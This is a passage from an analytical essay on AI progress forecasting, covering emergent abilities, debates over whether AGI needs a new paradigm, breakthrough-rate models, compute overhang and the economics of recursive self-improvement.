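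In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) responded that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests involved two ways of scoring, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its performance improved smoothly with size. They also made the abilities of image-recognition networks appear to emerge suddenly by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

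The reason is simple multiplication. Suppose that a task has n steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is p^n. If the model's error rate halves with each generation, the results are:

| Errors per step | One step right | All of 20 steps right | All of 100 steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
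| 20% | 80% | 1% | 0.00000002% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 88% | 53% |

The model improves by the same factor with each generation. But someone who tested it only on the 100-step task would see its success rate stay under 1 per cent for three generations and then rise to over 50 per cent in the next three. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so their results are less extreme, but the pattern is the same.

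The sudden rise is still real for people who need the whole task done. An employer can't use a program that gets 95 per cent of the steps in a tax return right if the return is wrong almost every time. A smooth improvement can therefore cross a threshold that matters. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that somebody who tracks the right underlying measure may see the threshold coming, but not that people usually know which measure that is.

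Later studies suggest that harsh scoring explains many but not all of the sudden gains. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by their loss in predicting text. On some tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve, even with scores that give partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that gives about eleven months of warning.

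A truly sudden ability of this kind would support the worry that gradual improvement can also take people by surprise. It would not support the view that AI needs a breakthrough, because these models gained the ability through more training with the same method.

### Where machines were ahead of people in October 2026

Some versions of the question about breakthroughs require only that the machine be more capable than people in many respects. AI systems had met that standard by October 2026.

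Mathematics is probably the clearest case. Few mathematicians, if any, could match Astra across all the fields that FrontierMath covers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public. A computer can check many of the proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Machines are also very good at finding security flaws in software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counts about 1,500 serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Persuasion is a more surprising strength. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

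People were still better at research that requires judgement about what is worth doing and whether it has worked. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Nearly all of this evidence comes from work at a computer, so we can't infer how well machines would do as nurses or plumbers.

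Machines gained these strengths within one paradigm, large language models, through many small improvements and one change of method equal to about a year of progress. The weaker form of the question therefore no longer depends on an undiscovered idea. AGI still might, because a single lasting weakness in judgement could keep a machine from reaching it, no matter how good it became at mathematics.

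## What researchers think is still missing

Researchers who expect language models to fall short of AGI usually point to a particular weakness, such as how much data the models need, and several have founded companies to fix the weakness they identified. They disagree about how much would change if someone succeeded. Byrnes expects the most sudden change and gives the most detailed reasons.

### Byrnes's argument

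Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, believes that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has. When he wrote, no AI system could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people do this without direction from a more intelligent species, so some algorithm can do it, but Byrnes believes that language models never will, whatever training or software anyone adds.

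Byrnes's evidence for the core is the fairly uniform cortex, the small genome, the short time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and the fact that people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations based on them do nothing useful. A correct and complete theory would let programmers simulate everything the cortex can do, so Byrnes concludes that an important learning method is still undiscovered. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that the method is simple, or that language models can't reach the same abilities in another way.

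Byrnes guesses that a machine with this method could learn to think at human level and speed on about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer. He puts the training at less than a thousandth of what language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so this comes to

2 × 10^25 ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP,

a fiftieth of the rough estimate for a human lifetime. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the chips that fill AI data centres. At full speed these perform about 10^16 FLOP per second between them, so the training would take 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days. This roughly matches his own guess of a couple of weeks.

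He also thinks that getting from the first clearly relevant version of the new method to superintelligence would take little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. By "relevant" he means that it does impressive things that language models can't, such as better AI research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, the same step takes millions of person-years.

Byrnes expects so little work mainly because language models get most of their power by imitating human text. This makes them useful quickly, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like machine would have to work things out for itself, as children in Nicaragua did when they had no sign language to copy and created one. It would be unimpressive for a long time, but a machine that had reached human understanding on its own could probably keep improving. AlphaZero, similarly, took a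 lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to go far beyond it. Developers could then give the machine more neurons, run it faster and make many copies. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

Byrnes therefore expects machines to take at most about two years to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. They might take no time at all if a single training run passed both points. They would not have to improve themselves for this to happen, although doing so could shorten the period further.

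He offers very different amounts of support for these claims:

| Claim | Support that Byrnes gives |
|---|---|
| A fairly simple core of intelligence exists | Argued from the human brain |
| Language models will never become superintelligent | Stated as a belief that he does not defend |
| One gaming GPU would be enough | A guess that he does not defend in this essay |
| 0 to 30 person-years from relevance to superintelligence | Argued from the simple core and the limits of imitation |
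| At most about two years | Inferred from the small amounts of research and compute |

The two undefended claims matter a great deal. If language models reach superintelligence first, the world will have changed completely before anyone needs the new method. If the method needs a data centre, only a few rich organisations can try it, and each experiment will be slow and expensive.

### Objections and replies

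Many people object that somebody would already have found a method this powerful. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely remain undiscovered for years after they become possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. Another is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that may have an elegant proof, but which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a $1 million prize. The suitcases, like fission, are weak evidence, since hardly anyone was looking. The Riemann Hypothesis is a better comparison because so many talented people have worked on it, but it shows only that a short answer can be very hard to find, not whether intelligence has one.

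A commenter on the essay argued that Byrnes's best evidence counts against him, because neuroscientists have looked for decades and still haven't found the brain's core algorithm, if it has one. The commenter added that if language models do stall, their earlier success is no reason to think that one simple insight would then be enough to build machines smarter than humans.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with Byrnes on most of this, replied that the necessary computing power had only just become cheap. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Earlier researchers could not afford many experiments on that scale, so their failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The cost of computing explains less of neuroscientists' failure, because they have always had the brain to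 study.

Another commenter suspected that AI researchers had already found the core and were disappointed by how crude it looked. Several newer kinds of network, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM (a redesigned LSTM), perform about as well as the transformer but not much better. He inferred that they all share a limit and that most progress comes from scale. He also quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Someone replied that the shared limit might come from the whole approach. I find this convincing because developers train all these networks to predict text, so their similar results may be better evidence about that task than about what other kinds of learning could achieve.

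Byrnes hardly argues with people who think language models will be the first machines smarter than humans, writing that we will find out fairly soon. The models have improved a great deal since his essay appeared. At the time, one commenter who worked a lot with mathematics wrote that OpenAI's o3 gave faulty proofs more than 95 per cent of the time when asked for anything nontrivial. Sixteen months later, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts. This makes Byrnes's belief harder to hold but doesn't refute it, because a computer can check many of those proofs, while a person building a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

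Byrnes argues that learning methods can differ enormously, and that the curves relating compute to performance for language models may be useless for predicting how another method will perform. The transformer and the LSTM already follow different curves, even though they are much more alike than a transformer and a brain. He is replying to people who accept that a new paradigm will come but see it as one more kind of machine learning.

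The last objection he considers is that AI agents will discover the new paradigm themselves, as part of a steady process of AI improving AI. He expects language models to help only as other research tools do, such as search engines and programming libraries. That prediction seems less plausible than it did in 2025, since AI systems have now designed a competitive learning rule and sped up the training of their successors. He also replies that who finds the method matters little, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. This second reply works only if the new method is as cheap and quick to develop as he thinks.

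### Whether the last steps would be quick

Greenblatt mainly objects that a weaker version of the new method would come first. He points out that a guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet getting from the first ones to today's took many years of research. Even if the brain's method is equally compact, early attempts at it might need a thousand times as much compute as a brain. Rich companies would then use large clusters to get the first useful results. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with far more hardware will have a system that automates much of AI research.

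He also questions how quickly AlphaZero-like systems pass the human range. Suppose a skilled Go player is two standard deviations above the average player and a strongly superhuman program is 7.5 above. Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's results that crossing this gap takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. If the first human-level machine needed only one GPU, this would be a minor obstacle, since a researcher could rent 300. But if it already used one of the world's largest clusters, and available compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a developer would need two to four years to get enough compute. Byrnes's forecast of a rapid transition therefore depends heavily on his undefended guess about compute.

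The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers could combine the new method with learning from human text, or with existing language models, which would make early versions useful sooner and smooth the transition. Byrnes thinks adding imitation would do more harm than good. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, and a module that made her repeat his words instead would hold back her learning.

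Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion-level program, and his new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that in this case language models would already be doing a large share of human work when the new paradigm arrived. Byrnes mainly expects the new paradigm to arrive in a world much like that of 2025, so his comparison fits Greenblatt's position better than his own.

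A further objection is that evolution changes brains in small steps and keeps the steps that help. If the human brain relies on, say, twenty innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so engineers who found only a few of them should also have something useful. Another commenter objected that engineers may find the innovations in a different order. People developed the steam engine from simpler engines that worked, but if you copied a modern one piece by piece, it might not run until you added the last piece.

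A breakthrough could be sudden even if intelligence isn't simple, because researchers who copy a finished design can skip the useful intermediate stages its original makers went through. The steam engine is a good example. This would apply mainly to people who are reverse-engineering the brain, since those who improve language models have to keep them working at every stage.

Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, assuming that no better-equipped group had built powerful AI first. He thought a less extreme jump, worth at least two years of overall AI progress, had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of happening before AI could fully automate AI research, and about a 20 per cent chance of happening at some point before superintelligence. Such a jump would be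 somewhat larger than the one that came with the first reasoning models. He also thought that if AGI arrived before 2035, there was around a 65 per cent chance that it would be basically a scaled-up language model, including reinforcement learning on practical tasks. These views are his judgement rather than calculations from a model, and he described them as unstable.

### Sutskever, LeCun and Patel

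Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

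Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Patel, 2025, *Ilya Sutskever*), meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, after some readers took him to mean that scaling was finished (The Decoder, 2025). Rising scores on existing tests are therefore compatible with his view. Testing it would require measuring how well models handle work that their developers did not prepare them for.

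LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded a start-up, AMI Labs. Before he left, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer. In September 2026, the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not consider language models a viable path to human-level AI.

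Yann LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, an internal representation of how the world works that lets them predict the results of actions. His design, JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), compresses what it observes into a summary and predicts the next summary, rather than every pixel of a video or every word of a text. For a film of a car on a tree-lined road, it could keep the car's direction and ignore the movement of each leaf. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and use the world model to test plans before carrying them out.

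A robot using the model V-JEPA 2 has moved particular objects on command without having seen them before. LeCun hopes that similar models will eventually break a goal such as entering a new market into steps, and those steps into smaller ones. So far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks, according to Transformer.

The same article uses driving to show how much experience machines need. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours for a licence, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. The system in Waymo's driverless taxis has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. The comparison exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, and has whatever abilities evolution provided.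 Waymo's cars also have to be much safer than a new driver. But even a large correction for these differences would leave a big gap. The problem also extends beyond language models, since Waymo's system is not one.

Patel thinks AI companies' spending shows that their models still can't learn on the job as people do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes firms that build practice tasks to teach models how to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might need, because they can learn as they work. He argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon be able to do the same, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

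The argument is slightly oversimplified. Greenblatt remarked, in his discussion with Byrnes, that people would also benefit from specially designed training data if everyone could copy a skill that one person had learned. A company that trains a model to use Excel can give the skill to every copy at once, which might be cheaper than having millions of copies learn it separately, even if each of them could. The spending suggests that models could not yet learn well on the job in 2025, but it is weaker evidence that they were far from doing so.

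All three men think that models learn less well than people, but none of these statements implies that a solution would be sudden or cheap, or that it would lead to Byrnes's two-year transition to superintelligence. Sutskever describes the new age of research as one "with big computers", and LeCun has spent decades on brain-inspired designs that have improved step by step.

### Why a missing idea might not cause much delay

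Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI, though people often infer that needing a new paradigm would make it distant (*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, 2026). He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. LeCun objects mainly to language models, not to deep learning as a whole. The missing step might therefore be about as big as the invention of the transformer in 2017 or, at most, of modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

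To estimate how long such a step might take, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if a paradigm is a years old,

chance that it lasts at least t more years = a ÷ (a + t).

Language models were nine years old in 2026, so the chance that they would last another three years without an equally important successor was 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent, leaving a 25 per cent chance of a successor. For deep learning, which was sixteen years old, the chance of a successor would reach 25 per cent after a little over five years. Alexander notes that people who think language models will be enough to reach AGI expect it in about the same time.

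The rule uses no information about AI except the age of the paradigm. It also gives a 10 per cent chance that nothing as important as the transformer will appear for another 81 years. The landmarks on Alexander's own list are unevenly spaced. Modern deep learning came 43 years after the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of network with several layers, and the transformer came only seven years after modern deep learning. The calculation also assumes that one such step would be enough. If McCarthy was right that AI needs several fundamental ideas, the first might arrive soon and the rest could still take a long time.

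Alexander expects the larger number of researchers to make up for the greater difficulty of finding new ideas. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, and he expects a new paradigm to become useful faster because the computers for large training runs now exist.

He suspects that people may hardly notice the paradigm change. As long as larger language models keep getting better, companies need not risk money on something else. If progress stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying alternatives researchers had already proposed, and the old trend would continue with whichever one worked. On this view, the best way to forecast progress is to extrapolate from language models, even if something else replaces them.

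This depends on a good alternative being available when companies need it. The wartime uranium teams also needed a better method, yet they gave up on centrifuges. Some AI companies are looking for alternatives before progress stops. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 for large world models.

Byrnes and Alexander expect very different consequences from a new paradigm. Alexander expects it to take over at about the level where language models stall, then improve at a similar rate. Byrnes expects progress to become far faster and cheaper, which would make extrapolating from language models useless. Alexander's view fits past changes in AI, but those all took place within deep learning, and Byrnes has a larger change in mind.

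Alexander also makes a simpler case for expecting progress to continue in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, published on 6 October 2026. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He accuses Pinker, a psychologist, of having doubted at each stage that AI could get much further. Repeated wrong predictions of this kind are a good reason to distrust the next claim that progress is about to stop. They are a weaker answer to Sutskever, who expects models to keep improving and still lack something, because a series of models can improve forever without reaching a given level.

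### What surveys and expert opinion can show

The most direct survey on whether present methods are enough comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research, which reported in March 2025, received answers from 475 people, most of them academics. 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

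This is strong evidence that many AI researchers did not expect scale alone to be enough, but it doesn't show that they expected a breakthrough. Someone who thought AGI would take a hundred modest improvements would have said that scaling was unlikely to work, and so would someone who expected one decisive idea. The phrase "current approaches" is also unclear. Reasoning models were only months old when the panel reported, and respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether their training counted as scaling or as something new.

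Opinion also depends on who is asked. Byrnes guesses that over 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Even if his guess is too high, this group seems to think very differently from the panel's respondents. Both groups are self-selected. People who take language models very seriously are more likely to work on their dangers, and academics who have spent their careers on other methods may be reluctant to believe those methods are unnecessary. Sutskever and LeCun have raised money for alternatives, and the largest AI companies have raised far more for scaling.

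Experts are probably more reliable about what models do badly now than about how to fix it. Researchers with different theories and commercial interests agree that models need too much data and learn poorly on the job, and outsiders can test both claims. Nobody can test whether one compact idea would fix these problems until somebody proposes it, and a promising proposal might stay secret. Sutskever told Patel that he had ideas about how models could learn as efficiently as people but could not discuss them freely.

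## What each view implies for forecasts

A forecaster who expects gradual improvement can extend a trend until it reaches the level of human ability. Someone who thinks AI is missing an idea has no such trend to extend and has to guess how often such ideas are discovered. The two methods can give the same median date for AGI but very different probabilities that it arrives next year.

### Extending a trend

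To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a measure of progress, a rate and a target. The record on Epoch AI's capabilities index stood at 167 in September 2026 and had been rising by about 14 points a year. If AGI corresponds to a score of 200, it is a little under two and a half years away (33 ÷ 14). If it corresponds to 250, it is about six years away. At 6.4 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning training, reaching those scores would take about five and thirteen years. Nobody knows which score to use, or whether any score would be enough.

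Forecasts also depend on which measure of progress they use. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI uses AI in its own research. He finds that the length of the real tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implies. AGI has to do messy work of this kind, so slow progress on it should count for more than fast progress on tidy tests, although the data cover only a few months at one company.

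### Estimating how often breakthroughs occur

Suppose instead that AGI needs one new idea, and that researchers are equally likely to find it in any year until they do. If r is the yearly rate,

chance of finding it within t years = 1 − e^(−r × t).

At a rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance is 39 per cent within ten years, and the median wait is just under 14 years. If AGI needs three ideas, one after another, and each takes five years on average, the formula becomes

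chance within t years = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t ÷ 5.

The median is then a little over 13 years, almost the same as before, but the rest of the forecast looks quite different:

| Years from now | One idea, 5% a year | Three ideas, five years each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 14% | 2% |
| 5 | 22% | 8% |
| 10 | 39% | 32% |
| 20 | 63% | 76% |
| 30 | 78% | 94% |

The chance of AGI within three years is six times as high if only one idea is missing, which makes the case for preparing now correspondingly stronger. But the two median forecasts are similar, so someone who heard only those would think the forecasters agreed.

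These figures are illustrative, because nobody can measure the rate well. At 1 per cent a year the median wait for a single idea is 69 years, and at 20 per cent it is three and a half. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover eleven years and contain one change of architecture. If such changes come at a steady rate, the 95 per cent range for that rate runs from about 0.2 to 51 per cent a year, which gives median waits from about 300 years down to 16 months. This estimate is for ideas as important as the transformer, and the idea needed for AGI may be rarer.

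AI research began in earnest about seventy years ago and has not produced AGI. If the chance of success had been a constant 4.3 per cent a year, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of going this long without it. This record is weak evidence against a higher rate now, because far more people work on AI than in most of those years. At a constant 5 per cent a year, the median wait from now would be 14 years. If the rate starts at 5 per cent and doubles every five years as the field grows, the median wait falls to under eight years. The rate would stay constant if ideas became harder to find as fast as the field grew.

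A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should also lower the forecast as years pass without success. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent a year, the chance of success within ten years is 48 per cent. After ten years without success, the higher rate is much less plausible, and the chance for the next ten years falls to about 20 per cent.

Most people are also unsure whether AGI needs a new idea at all. Suppose there is an even chance that present methods will produce AGI in exactly six years, and that otherwise it will arrive when someone finds one new idea, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance of AGI within three years is then 7 per cent, and the chance that it takes more than ten is 30 per cent. Someone who fully trusted the trend would put both at zero. Allowing for breakthroughs therefore raises the probability of both very early and very late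 arrival, although people usually cite breakthroughs as a reason to expect only one of these.

### How much warning there would be

If progress is gradual, people can see what goes wrong with weaker machines and try out safeguards before stronger ones arrive. How much time they have depends on the speed of progress. If the length of task that machines can manage doubles every year, a machine that can do a week's work appears two years before one that can do four weeks' work. If it doubles every four months, the gap is eight months. A breakthrough that needs a lot of engineering can give more warning than either. Nuclear fission, for example, was discovered six and a half years before the first atomic bomb.

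If a single idea is missing, the year before someone finds it looks like any other year, so any warning has to come between that discovery and the capable machine. Byrnes estimates that a machine could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years. If three ideas are missing, the first two could serve as warnings, but only if people recognise them and know how many remain.

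Outsiders can also miss gradual progress, because they see only what companies show them. OpenAI had a model that could write hundreds of mathematical manuscripts before anyone outside the company could use it. Weaker versions of a model may likewise exist for months inside a company without outsiders seeing them.

### Why a late idea could be more abrupt

The amount of warning also depends on how much compute is available when somebody finds the idea. An overhang exists when far more compute is already in place than a new method needs. Suppose a new method could produce a human-level machine with 10^25 FLOP. Google used about a quarter of that to train PaLM in 2022, so a company with the same compute would have built a weaker version first. The largest training runs of 2025 used 50 times as much compute as the method would need. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, the largest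 runs of 2028 will use about 4,600 times as much.

The company that made the discovery could use its surplus computing power to finish a training run planned for 100 days in two, or to go well past human level on its first serious attempt. If matching a brain takes roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could also run about 100,000 copies at once. So if computers have long been fast enough, as McCarthy thought, the arrival would be more sudden with each year that the idea stays undiscovered. A pause in training would have a similar effect if companies kept buying chips.

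An overhang exists only if a new method needs much less compute than companies already have. If the method needs as much compute as language models do, or has to learn from slow experience in the physical world, the spare chips will not help much.

### Fast progress without a breakthrough

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could make progress very fast through ordinary improvements alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research yields better methods. The strength of this loop is

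return to research × extra research effort per index point × points gained from better methods.

They set the first factor at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both been growing about threefold a year. They set the last factor at 6.5, because multiplying training compute by about 2.7 has added 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, and they assume that better methods work like extra compute. Progress keeps accelerating if the product of the factors exceeds 1, which requires each additional point on the index to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

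The middle factor is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, when the company's best model scored about 16 points lower, studies had not found a clear gain. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, it rises about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

The strength of the loop would then be 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. One improvement would lead to further improvements worth 0.59 as much, those to others worth 0.35, and so on. The series adds up to about 2.4, so AI would more than double the effect of each advance, but the process would still die out without more people and compute. At 13 per cent per point instead of 9, the total would be about 6.5, and just above 15 per cent it would have no limit. A fairly small error in the estimate could therefore change the forecast from a useful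 tool to an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only engineering, and labor is only one input to research. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

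Forecasters had not expected much acceleration so soon. In a pilot study by METR (2025), eight experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective compute, which combines compute with better methods, would triple in speed by 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. This estimate covers one company and doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a loop with a strength of 0.59 could also eventually more than double the speed of progress.

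### What could hold the loop back

AI systems that do research would still have to test their ideas, and tests use compute. Only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas with the same chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any compute, the total would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls at whatever AI can't yet improve. They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made quick gains at first but little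 further progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while the returns from spending on people fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run.

Scale-dependent improvements would be a more basic limit. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of how the quality of methods, A, and training compute, T, determine capability:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T.

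The second model is a deliberately extreme case in which better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000 in both models. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability rises to 100,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second until compute also increases. When T reaches 1,000 too, capability in the second model is a million.

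In the second model, self-improvement with a fixed number of chips soon stops. But the same formula makes an overhang worse. If T had reached 1,000 while A was still 100, the better method would raise capability tenfold at once. Which effect matters more depends on whether ideas or chips are scarce when AI takes over the research.

The transformer's growing advantage suggests that the real world is somewhere between the two models, though Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. Developers have spent more on compute every year, so they have looked for methods that work well at large scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute might find methods that make better use of small runs. This is plausible, but nobody has looked for such methods with the effort that companies put into large models. The 15 per cent threshold doesn't account for scale dependence, so the true threshold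 may be higher.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow the loop of AI improving AI without stopping it. Experiments can reuse the same data, so quantity matters little. Quality is a bigger problem, because companies now improve data largely by collecting what skilled people know. Once AI surpasses those people, it has to create better examples than any that exist.

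New ideas would also carry what Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. If an AI system invents a successor, no such material will exist, and the system may be worse at research on the successor than it was on the transformer. It could write practice material for itself, though this would take resources, or it could avoid unfamiliar methods.

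Forethought argues that these handicaps apply about equally to every step. If successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, a 50 per cent handicap makes them 18, 9 and 4.5. Progress is slower but still accelerates, and Forethought would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long. The assumption of an equal handicap would fail if good data became harder to create at each level. Forethought also concedes that scale dependence could very plausibly prevent the explosion. If methods would improve only half as fast with training compute held constant, its estimate of the loop's strength would halve.

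In this account, gradual improvements first make AI systems better than people at AI research, and the breakthrough comes later, when those systems discover a learning method that needs as little data as a person does. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might instead get very good at making improvements that a computer can check quickly, but stay much worse at finding major new ideas. They don't rule out that a search for better test scores could turn up such an idea.

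### What current forecasts assume

Published forecasts often give dates for different events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast when AI will automate coding at the leading AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a large panel. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023.

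| Forecast | What has to happen | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead, August 2026 | The leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than only on the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
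| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | None stated |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
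| AI Impacts, 2023 survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

The last two rows describe almost the same achievement, yet their medians are 69 years apart, so the wording of the question evidently affected the researchers' answers. The 2047 median was also 13 years earlier than the one in the same group's survey a year before. All of these answers predate the first reasoning models.

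The AI Futures Project forecasts by extending trends. Its preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up coding and assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates are a current speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of five months, and full automation at about 20 times. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is spring 2028. With the doubling time of three and a half months that Anthropic's employee surveys suggest, the forecast is late 2027. If the current speed-up is instead only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the forecast is 2030.

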